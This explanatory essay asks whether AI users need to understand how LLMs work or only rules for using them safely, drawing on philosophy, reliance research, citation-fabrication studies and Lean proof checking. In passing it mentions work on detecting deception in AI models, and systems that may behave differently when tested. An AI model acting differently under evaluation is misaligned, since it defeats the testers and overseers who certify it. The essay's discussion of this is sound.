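# Whether AI Users Need to Understand How the System Works or Only How to Use It Safely

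## What would it mean to understand how an AI system works?

People disagree about how much someone needs to know to use or supervise an AI system. Some think it is enough to have good instructions on what to ask, what to withhold, what to check and when to stop. Others think users also need some idea of what happens inside the system, because nobody can list every way it can go wrong and users will eventually meet a problem the instructions don't cover.

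The dispute now mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs also drive AI agents, programs that let an LLM take actions such as searching the web or running code. An LLM is a black box to almost all its users, who see only what goes in and what comes out. But "understanding how it works" can mean several things, and whether users need that understanding depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

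### How developers make an LLM and how it produces text

A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training. In the first phase, pre-training, they feed the network the opening of a document (a news article, a piece of code, a forum thread) and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Prediction can be demanding. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a text that begins with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, which the network can continue correctly only if it has learned some procedure for multiplication.

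Pre-training produces a network that can continue any text but is not yet a convenient assistant, so developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Some of this training uses examples of an assistant following instructions well. In other training, people judge competing answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers write the training procedure, but nobody specifies how the network should arrive at an answer. The computations inside the finished model develop during training.

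*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when somebody types a question. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum"). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers refines each list step by step, using information from the tokens before it. The last step gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. Each run uses only the model's weights and the text so far. If the assistant has a search tool, the pages it retrieves become part of that text. The user sees none of this, because a chat window presents the reply as one finished block.

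### Four levels of knowledge

A person can use an LLM sensibly without knowing any of that. *Rules of use* are instructions that a person can follow without knowing why they work, such as "never paste a patient's name into the chat window". An employee can learn them from a one-page policy.

A person who goes beyond rules has a mental model, a picture of the system that they use to predict what it will do. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish a *functional model*, which is knowing how to use a computer but not how it works in detail, from a *structural model*, which adds an understanding of how and why it works. For example, they built an internet radio station that recommended songs and told every participant that it would try to play music by similar artists. They taught only half of the participants how the software judged similarity, which was by comparing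 the words people use to describe an artist's music and weighting each word by its importance.

A functional model of an LLM might include knowing that a chatbot is good at rewording a letter, does better with an example to follow, and sometimes gets facts wrong. Regular users learn such things by trial and error. A structural model adds roughly the account of training and tokens given above, and the people who have one are usually programmers or those who have taken a course or read about the subject. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction for an LLM writing assistant. One group watched a video on how to use it, and the other watched a video that also explained how it works.

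Kulesza and colleagues distinguish the soundness of a mental model (its accuracy) from its completeness (its level of detail). Completeness matters most when something breaks, since knowing how to use a computer does not help much when it will not turn on. But a detailed model can still be wrong, and wrong models can be surprisingly hard to correct, even when people know of evidence against them.

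*Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of which internal computations produced a particular output. Someone can know about layers and tokens without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by reading and altering a model's internal states, but developers still have only part of this knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe three rival pictures of an AI assistant (a rigid pattern-matcher, an inscrutable alien, and something like a digital human). They then defend a refinement, in which the LLM resembles an author and the assistant a character in the author's story, but say they are unsure how complete this account is. Requiring users to understand an LLM "as its makers do" is therefore a weaker requirement than it seems.

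### Machine, tool or agent

An older distinction from philosophy helps explain why people manage with so little understanding of how a system works. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. One can work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature (the physical stance), assume that it will do what it was designed to do (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent and ask what an agent with its beliefs and desires would do (the intentional stance). Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess programs of the day, which had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design.

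Predicting a system's behavior without working through its physics is reliable only under certain conditions. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell at a glance when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics. Design-stance predictions, which assume that a machine works as designed, fail when it malfunctions. Intentional-stance predictions can fail even when the machine works as designed, if the design makes it less rational than the predictor assumed.

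In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) based three short videos about LLMs on the three stances. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text (physical stance). Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit (design stance). The third presented them as companions with intentions (intentional stance). Describing an AI "agent" as wanting to finish its task also takes the intentional stance.

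The match between the physical stance and the machine video is looser than it looks, though. A truly physical account of an LLM would be about electric charges in chips, and nobody predicts a chatbot's answers that way. Dennett allowed for design-stance descriptions at many grains, from a clock's dial down to its gears, and an account of tokens and layers seems to be one of these. On this reading functional and structural models both belong to the design stance, and they differ in what they count as a breakdown. If an LLM is a device for finding references, an invented reference is a malfunction. If it is a device for producing probable text, it can invent a reference while working normally. (Developers train for accuracy too, so they would still call it a failure.)

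Most people slip into the intentional stance with chatbots, treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. This often serves them well, but it is less reliable than with people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a paper on how to tell whether a model is deceiving someone, explains that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as a cue for role-play.

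### Whose understanding is in question?

Dennett matched each of his stances to a job. A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. Something similar holds for AI, where discussions of "the user" often fail to distinguish three roles.

An everyday user decides whether to act on an output, mostly for their own purposes. A professional who works with AI, such as a doctor or a benefits officer, makes decisions that affect other people and has to answer for them. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court sanctioned an attorney whose brief contained cases that ChatGPT had made up. An expert assessor, who may work for a developer, a regulator or an independent laboratory, judges whether a system is fit for release or for a given use. The assessor therefore has to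 form a view about thousands of outputs that nobody has seen yet.

Arguments about understanding often apply a point about one of these roles to another. People drive safely without knowing how an engine works, which is relevant to what everyday users need to know but not to what a vehicle inspector should know. Similarly, if someone should be able to find out why a system failed, that does not mean everyone in the office should.

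### One false citation, seen from each level

A chatbot asked for a source may confidently give the authors, title, journal and year of an article that does not exist. This is common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and compared the share they could not match to any real work with the share before LLMs came into use. From the excess, they estimate that four large collections of papers took in 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Most were scattered among genuine ones, a few per paper. In a set of biology preprints that the researchers followed to publication, reviewers and editors missed most of the invented references, and 85.3% were still there in the journal version.

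A user who knows only the rule "look up every reference before using it" cannot predict anything about this citation but will find out that it is false. The rule works well where people can apply it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three search-equipped models a small program that tests whether a web link opens and whether the page ever existed. The share of dead links in their answers fell from between 4.9% and 16% to under 1%, although the program was inconclusive for another 10 to 20% of links. The program contains no theory of language models. It also does not check whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, so a link that opens may still be a bad reference.

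With a functional model, the user can predict where the system is likely to fail. Someone who has often asked chatbots for references may have noticed that short lists are more accurate than long ones. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine fairly small models produce references from memory, without web search. In all nine, the share of correct titles fell as the number of references per request rose from five to fifteen; for a Mistral model it fell from 53% to 34%. So the user asks for three references or switches on web search. The weakness of such knowledge is that it comes from experience with particular products, so it may not apply to others. In tests by Rao and colleagues, Google's "deep research" agent had the worst record of the ten systems compared, with 13.3% of its links apparently invented, although users might expect such agents, which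 search in many steps and write long reports, to cite more reliably than a chatbot doing a single search. The figure for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%.

A user with a structural model of the chatbot can work out what a false citation will look like. Without search, the chatbot has no catalogue to consult, so it produces a likely sequence of names and title words. The format will therefore be perfect, and the tone will not indicate whether the citation is real. Famous names should appear often because they are more likely. The evidence fits this fairly well. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an early study by Walters and Wilder, which found that fabricated citations often attached real authors to fictitious titles. Where Zhao and colleagues could link the names in invented references to real scientists, those scientists had published 68.8% more than the scientists named in comparable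 genuine references. A user who reasons this way will not be reassured by recognising an author. They also will not rely on the chatbot to confirm that the article is real, because without search its second answer comes from the same weights as the first. To find out whether a particular citation is false, they still need to look it up, as the rule prescribes.

Mechanistic understanding could in principle help show whether a particular answer is made up. Chen, Quan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to distinguish correct from incorrect citation fields, and these performed well above chance. However, a classifier that detected false titles was nearly useless on false author names, which suggests that fabrication has no single internal signature. The researchers also found that 224 of the model's roughly 1.8 million neurons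 were linked to false titles. Amplifying these neurons fourfold reduced the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching them off raised it to 82.8%, but each condition covered only about a hundred references, so the gain amounts to six or seven titles. The drop is much stronger evidence that these neurons matter. These results cover only one model and computer-science topics. A developer might use such findings to build a warning system, but users can't apply them directly because a chat window gives no access to the model's internal states.

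### Relying too much and too little

How well a user fares depends on whether an AI's output is right and whether they accept it. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

| | The citation is real | The citation is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
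| **The user rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance gets less attention, probably because it is less likely to cause public embarrassment. Courts don't sanction lawyers for leaving out a good precedent, for example. But a user who hears that chatbots invent references and then discards all of them has only replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. Rismani and colleagues note that inaccurate or incomplete mental models can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

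Terms such as "appropriate reliance" describe outcomes, whatever the user's reasons. Someone who accepts every reference an AI system gives without checking it relies appropriately whenever the reference happens to be real. To tell judgement from luck, researchers have to observe how people respond to a mixture of right and wrong outputs, and count how often they accept wrong ones and reject right ones.

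## When is it reasonable to rely on a system nobody involved understands?

Accepting an AI's answer without checking it isn't always careless. People accept what doctors, maps and calculators tell them, usually with good reason. Those who think AI users can manage without understanding tend to have an argument like this in mind:

1. A belief or decision can be justified because it comes from a reliable source.
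2. People can establish that a source is reliable without knowing how it works.
3. So people can be justified in relying on a source that they don't understand.

This argument is not specific to AI. Philosophers developed much of it while thinking about human experts, computer simulations and drugs, none of which is quite like a chatbot.

### Relying on people who know

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended the first premise for experts. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence, and nobody has time to collect the evidence for everything they believe. Hardwig argued that if an expert has good reasons for a belief, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does, then the layperson's belief is rational too, even if the layperson could not follow the expert's reasons. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would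 end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. If such articles contain knowledge, either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

But Hardwig adds the condition that the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A patient who trusts a cardiologist can assume that somebody ran the trials and read the results. When a chatbot invents a reference, there is no such person. Even when its answer comes from something an expert wrote, the user can't tell from the answer alone whether the model reproduced it correctly. Under Hardwig's argument, users therefore don't need to understand a subject if somebody else does, but that isn't enough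 to justify relying on LLMs.

### Relying on a track record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take up the harder case, where no person can follow the whole process. They write about computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, you can expect another tomorrow as long as you can still use the machine, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

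Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anybody knows it. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have grounds for calling it reliable, and they describe four:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
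- Robustness analysis, which means building several different models and seeing whether they agree. One team compared two very differently constructed simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because experts have their idiosyncrasies.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this to medicine, using an imagined system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, hospital staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at that dose. They doubt that an explanation could replace reliability as grounds for that belief. If a second program produces a heatmap or decision tree to explain the first, the staff need some reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Durán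 and Jongsma do accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

These grounds apply unevenly to LLMs. Validation applies best, since anyone can compare a model's answers with known ones. Verification is harder because nobody has a mathematical model of a good answer to an open question. Chatbots from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text and can repeat its mistakes, so their agreement may not show robustness. A user who asks three chatbots the same question probably learns less than an epidemiologist who compares two independently designed simulations.

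### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine offers the best-known support for the second premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions.

Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The investigators stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

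If an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than one doctors can follow, some patients will lose their health or their lives if doctors choose the one they can follow. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice".

The drug analogy shows that people can establish that something is reliable without knowing how it works. But regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, after trials on patients with those conditions, and the tablet stays the same from year to year. A general-purpose chatbot isn't tested and approved for particular uses in this way, and it changes over time.

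### Are people any easier to see into?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, value transparency but worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, demanding a kind of explanation that humans can't provide either. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons for a decision, but people often make up such reasons afterwards and may not be aware of the hunches that actually decided the matter.

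In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers suggest that users could question an AI the way people question each other to learn whom to trust. Users could change an assumption, ask for reasons or point out a contradiction. Chater and Myers acknowledge that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter. The reasons an LLM gives may also have little to do with the computation that produced its answer.

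In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that human decisions are opaque but denies that this settles what we should demand of machines. Human opacity is much the same from person to person and changes slowly, so people know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems differ widely in their data and goals, and they develop fast. For example, a prejudiced loan officer will be prejudiced in familiar ways, while a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that algorithms should sometimes be held to higher standards of transparency than people.

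Hill seems right that the kind of opacity matters as well as the amount. The double-standard argument shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a system, because by that standard nobody could rely on people either, but it gives no evidence that any particular system is reliable.

### A general-purpose system has no single error rate

Under computational reliabilism, the standard for relying on a system is that it gives trustworthy results "most of the time". How often a chatbot does so depends on what people ask it. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of routine questions correctly but only 59% of rare ones. If 10% of the questions in a test are rare, its accuracy on the test is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. For a specialist whose questions are half routine and half rare, its accuracy is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%.

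| Per 1,000 questions | 10% rare | 50% rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to routine questions | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong answers to rare questions | 41 | 205 |
| All wrong answers | 50 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 79% |

Using the same system, the specialist gets more than four times as many wrong answers as the headline figure implies. Even for the typical user, 82% of the errors come from a tenth of the questions. Someone who has asked mostly routine questions for months may have seen hardly any errors, and so may be overconfident when a rare question comes up.

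The natural response is to measure reliability separately for each kind of task and to use the system only where it has done well, as regulators do with drugs. This works fairly well for something like dose-AI, which performs one task, though reliability measured at one hospital may not hold at another. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

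The reply is weaker for a chatbot. Separate figures help only if users can tell which kind of question they are asking, and a rare question may look ordinary to the person asking it. Real questions also don't fall neatly into two groups. But users can test the system on cases from their own work where they already know the answer. A tax adviser who does this with fifty old cases gets a rough figure for that practice's mix of questions, although a sample that small can easily miss an uncommon but serious error.

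### The system changes with each version

Goldman's espresso example depends on the machine staying at your disposal. When a developer replaces a model, users have a new machine, often under the same name and at the same web address, and what they learned about the old one may no longer be true. Hill's point about stability has a practical application here, because a model can be replaced overnight, while a doctor's judgement doesn't usually change that quickly.

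Better average performance does not remove the problem. Suppose a new version of the system above gets 99.5% of routine questions right but only 57% of rare ones. On the test with 10% rare questions, its accuracy rises from 95% to about 95.3%, so the developer can truthfully announce an improvement. But for the specialist, accuracy falls from 79% to about 78.3%.

One reply is to retest the system each time it changes, before relying on the new version. Medical device regulators already have to deal with such changes. *Trust in Medical AI* describes a US Food and Drug Administration framework that allows AI-driven medical products to keep improving, provided that safeguards remain in place. A hospital or company can also insist on a fixed version and repeat its own tests before switching. This answers the objection for organisations with the staff and contracts to do so. A person using a chatbot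 at home usually has neither, and may not even know that the model has changed.

### Someone has to certify the reliability

If users rely on a system because others have found it reliable, those others need their own grounds for trusting it, as Durán and Formanek accept. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, is only as good as the random number generator that sets its starting positions, so researchers need reason to trust the generator as well. Durán and Formanek describe this as a chain of reliable processes and say they cannot answer the question of where it ends.

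A defender of the argument can reply that certifying a system as reliable takes evidence that it is reliable, not knowledge of how it works. The people who ran the lithium trials counted how many patients improved. Someone could likewise certify dose-AI by comparing its doses with the right ones, without knowing what any of its weights do. This reply seems correct, and it meets a modified form of Hardwig's condition, since the chain now ends with someone who has evidence about the system's record.

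But laypeople have to find a certifier they can trust. Hardwig thinks they can spot only the more obvious quacks and mostly have to check on one expert by asking other experts. He also says they may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome. A developer that tests and sells its own model has such an interest, so reports from independent testers should count for more. It is unclear whether outside testing can provide enough evidence for high-stakes uses, and this is difficult to settle for systems that may behave differently under test.

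Even well-certified reliability justifies believing a system's output more directly than acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Even if they all accept the prediction, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The first they discuss is this gap between justified belief and justified action.

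### When the user can check the answer itself

These objections matter little if someone can check each output without relying on the system that produced it. Mathematics now provides the clearest example. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field. This is Hardwig's problem again, because no mathematician can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, eases the bottleneck by checking proofs mechanically.

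Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as Lean code. A small core program, the kernel, then rejects the proof if any step does not follow, and it applies the same check whoever wrote the proof. If an AI produced nine bad proofs for every good one, the kernel would still pick out the good one, so users would not need to know the AI's error rate or which version of the AI they had.

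On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

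The three withdrawals are weak statistical evidence because they all trace back to a single error, which had about a 55% chance of falling among the manuscripts without Lean code by chance alone. The way Lean works is better evidence, because its kernel rejects any proof that depends on an invalid step.

But the kernel can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon, the code for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*,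 point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument, so the code may establish the theorem even though the paper's argument is wrong. A reader therefore has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, which takes knowledge of mathematics and Lean but not of neural networks.

The kernel itself could be faulty, and Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created the language, stresses that the kernel is small and that other programs can check the same proofs independently. So nobody needs to understand the model, partly because some people understand the checker.

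The same method works for some software. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input, which testing could not have shown.

Some everyday tasks also have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A user can put the solution of an equation back into the equation, or go through a seating plan to make sure nobody is next to an ex-husband. They can try a spreadsheet formula on last year's figures, for which they already know the total.

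Often the user can check only part of what matters. A reference may be real but not support the claim, and a valid Lean proof may prove something other than the intended claim. A program that works on a few examples may fail on others. Someone who asks for a polite letter in their own language can judge the tone immediately, but any facts the chatbot has added need a separate check.

Other tasks take as much work to check as to do, or the user can't check them. To find out whether a summary has left out something important, the user has to read the original. They need an expert to check a translation into a language they can't read, or an assurance that a symptom is harmless. The outcome will show whether a forecast was right, but too late for anyone who has already acted on it. An agent can't unsend an email, so a check is useful only if the agent asks before it acts. In all these cases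 the user has to rely on the system's track record, and needs to know whether that record comes from questions like theirs.

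## What does understanding give that a good set of rules does not?

Most rules for using AI come from experience. For example, people noticed that chatbots invent references, so employers began telling staff to look up every one. While the system and the questions stay much the same, someone who follows the rule does about as well as someone who also knows the reason for it. The case for understanding is mostly about what happens when the system or the questions change.

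### Knowing that a rule works and knowing why

In *Explanation*, the philosopher Woodward argues that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so someone who has it can say how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Some perfectly reliable generalisations don't allow this. No man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one.

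A rule for using AI can fail if it relies on a sign of good answers rather than on what makes them good. Suppose an office worker notices that a chatbot's answers are more often right when they contain links, and tells colleagues to trust answers with links. This may work well while a search tool supplies both the links and better information. If a colleague turns search off and asks the chatbot to add links, it may still add some, but the answers will be no better.

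Someone who has been told the reason for a rule understands it only if they can apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention. For example, a person who can repeat that chatbots invent references "because they predict text" understands that reason only if they can use it to work out what to expect when a chatbot gives a quotation.

Explanations also differ in depth. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use a formula for the height of a plant:

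height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are constants and U stands for unknown influences. The formula explains something, since it gives a rough estimate of how much taller the plant would be with more water. But it fails if the gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would probably still hold in that case, which makes it a deeper explanation.

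Their other example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, h = 4.9t², where h is the height in metres and t the time in seconds. It correctly predicts that a stone dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds. On Mars the stone would take about 3.3 seconds, but Galileo's law still predicts about two, because 4.9 depends on the Earth's mass and radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they work on both planets.

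Hitchcock and Woodward add that shallow generalisations are often more accurate than deeper ones in the conditions they were made for, especially in biology and the social sciences. A gardener's formula for one greenhouse may be more accurate there than a plant physiologist's theory. Similarly, a well-tested rule may serve a chatbot user better in routine work than any theory of LLMs.

### When the rules run out

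A company's policy may tell staff to check references but not mention phone numbers. An employee who knows only the policy has little reason to check a list of suppliers' numbers that a chatbot has produced without search. An employee who understands how the chatbot produces text can see that the two cases are alike, because a phone number, like a reference, has a familiar format that the chatbot can fill with likely details.

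Understanding also helps people notice when a rule has stopped applying. "Don't ask a chatbot about recent events" was good advice when chatbots could draw only on their training, which had ended months earlier. Someone who knows the reason for the rule can see that a search tool changes the situation, while someone who knows only the rule may keep avoiding questions the system can now answer, a form of under-reliance.

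Understanding also helps when part of a system fails. Smith and Collins (1983), in *Applied Cognitive Science*, review work on how people picture devices such as a door buzzer. If a person's picture of each part assumes that the whole device works, it is useful only while the device is intact. A person who thinks of a chatbot's search tool as "the part that makes answers true" will not know what to expect when a search finds nothing. If they think of it as a part that adds text to the conversation, they can see that the LLM may still produce an answer without that text.

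Smith and Collins also describe an experiment in which people assembled a simple circuit with a battery, a switch and a bulb. Some received only the steps, while others also read about how the parts fitted together or how electricity flowed through them. Both kinds of explanation helped people carry out the steps more accurately, remember them better and find faults in the circuit. But the description of the parts helped even though it may not have given readers a true model of how the circuit worked. The result is therefore clearer evidence for explaining things than for teaching mechanisms. A circuit with three main parts is also far easier to reason about than an LLM.

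### Mistaking the system for a person

Users learn little from rules of use about what kind of thing a chatbot is, and many assume it is something like a person. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that remembering how LLMs work protects people from this mistake.

Shanahan separates the bare LLM, which only gives probabilities for the next token, from the chatbot built around it. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably produce "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, it will produce "the Shire". Readers know that the first answer is about the real world and the second is about a novel, but the bare model is just producing a likely continuation in both cases.

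In another of Shanahan's examples, Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob says Burundi, and so does a simple chatbot. Bob knows who is asking and wants to inform her, and if she doubted him he could look it up or argue the point. The chatbot can do none of this, so Shanahan thinks it doesn't "know" the answer in the sense that Bob does. Saying that it knows is harmless as long as everyone treats this as shorthand. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but they don't try to correct a device by asking it to do better.

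A user who complains to a chatbot about an invented reference may get an apology and a promise to be more careful, and may then trust the next reference more. An apology from a person would be some evidence of better work to come, but the chatbot's apology just adds text to the conversation. It does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without that text unless the software carries it over. A chatbot's claims about feelings call for even more caution. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little evidence or argument that could justify taking seriously an LLM's claims about its own consciousness.

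Shanahan's argument applies best to chatbots that only produce text. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects the reading that these systems are "just" next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. In Shanahan's view, the word "belief" fits a system better as it gains ways of finding things out. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, but a robot with a camera might be able to, and a system that retrieves web pages can look up answers to some questions. Many assistants can now search and run code, so a user who thinks of them as text generators with no outside access may also be mistaken.

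This is an argument about how to use words. It gives good reason to expect that people who remember the mechanism will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but experiments would have to test whether they do.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

People wanted to understand the models used in high-stakes decisions before today's chatbots existed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to using a black box and then building a second model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%. If it always agreed, the black box would be unnecessary. Rudin wanted courts and hospitals to use models that people could read instead.

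The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

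A judge who reads these rules can see what they leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suggests that many judges may not know this. Those who don't can't sensibly combine the score with the facts of the case. Typing errors are also more likely on long forms. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

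Rudin suggested a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would exclude an LLM only where such an alternative exists. Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of convictions. Nobody has an interpretable model that can summarise a contract, so the rule would permit an LLM for that. But if a court wanted to use an LLM to predict who will be arrested again, Rudin's argument would apply in full.

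### People overrate their grasp of mechanisms

One objection to teaching people how systems work is that they may only think they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard evidence, a set of experiments that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

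People overrated their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This favours rules, since people seem better at judging whether they know a set of steps than whether they know how something works.

Part of the illusion may come from confusing the ability to use a device with knowledge of its insides. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including cars and staplers. Students who saw pictures of whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the same devices with their parts exposed averaged 4.22. Regular chatbot users, like the first group, see only the whole device.

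Education doesn't always stop people from overrating their understanding. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that better-educated people judged their knowledge of familiar topics accurately but overrated their understanding of topics related to their college major, because they had forgotten more detail than they realised. A course on AI could likewise leave people overconfident a few years later. Chatbots may add to this overconfidence, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

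However, the size of the illusion is hard to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. So the drop in the original experiments may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, not only the discovery of particular gaps.

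The illusion of understanding is a good reason to distrust people who say they understand a system, but partial understanding can still be useful. Zemla and Corral point out that a cyclist can diagnose a loose chain without fully understanding how a bicycle works. Anyone teaching people about LLMs should therefore test whether learners can predict what a system will do in a new situation, since asking them whether they understand it reveals little.

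### Is interpretability what people need?

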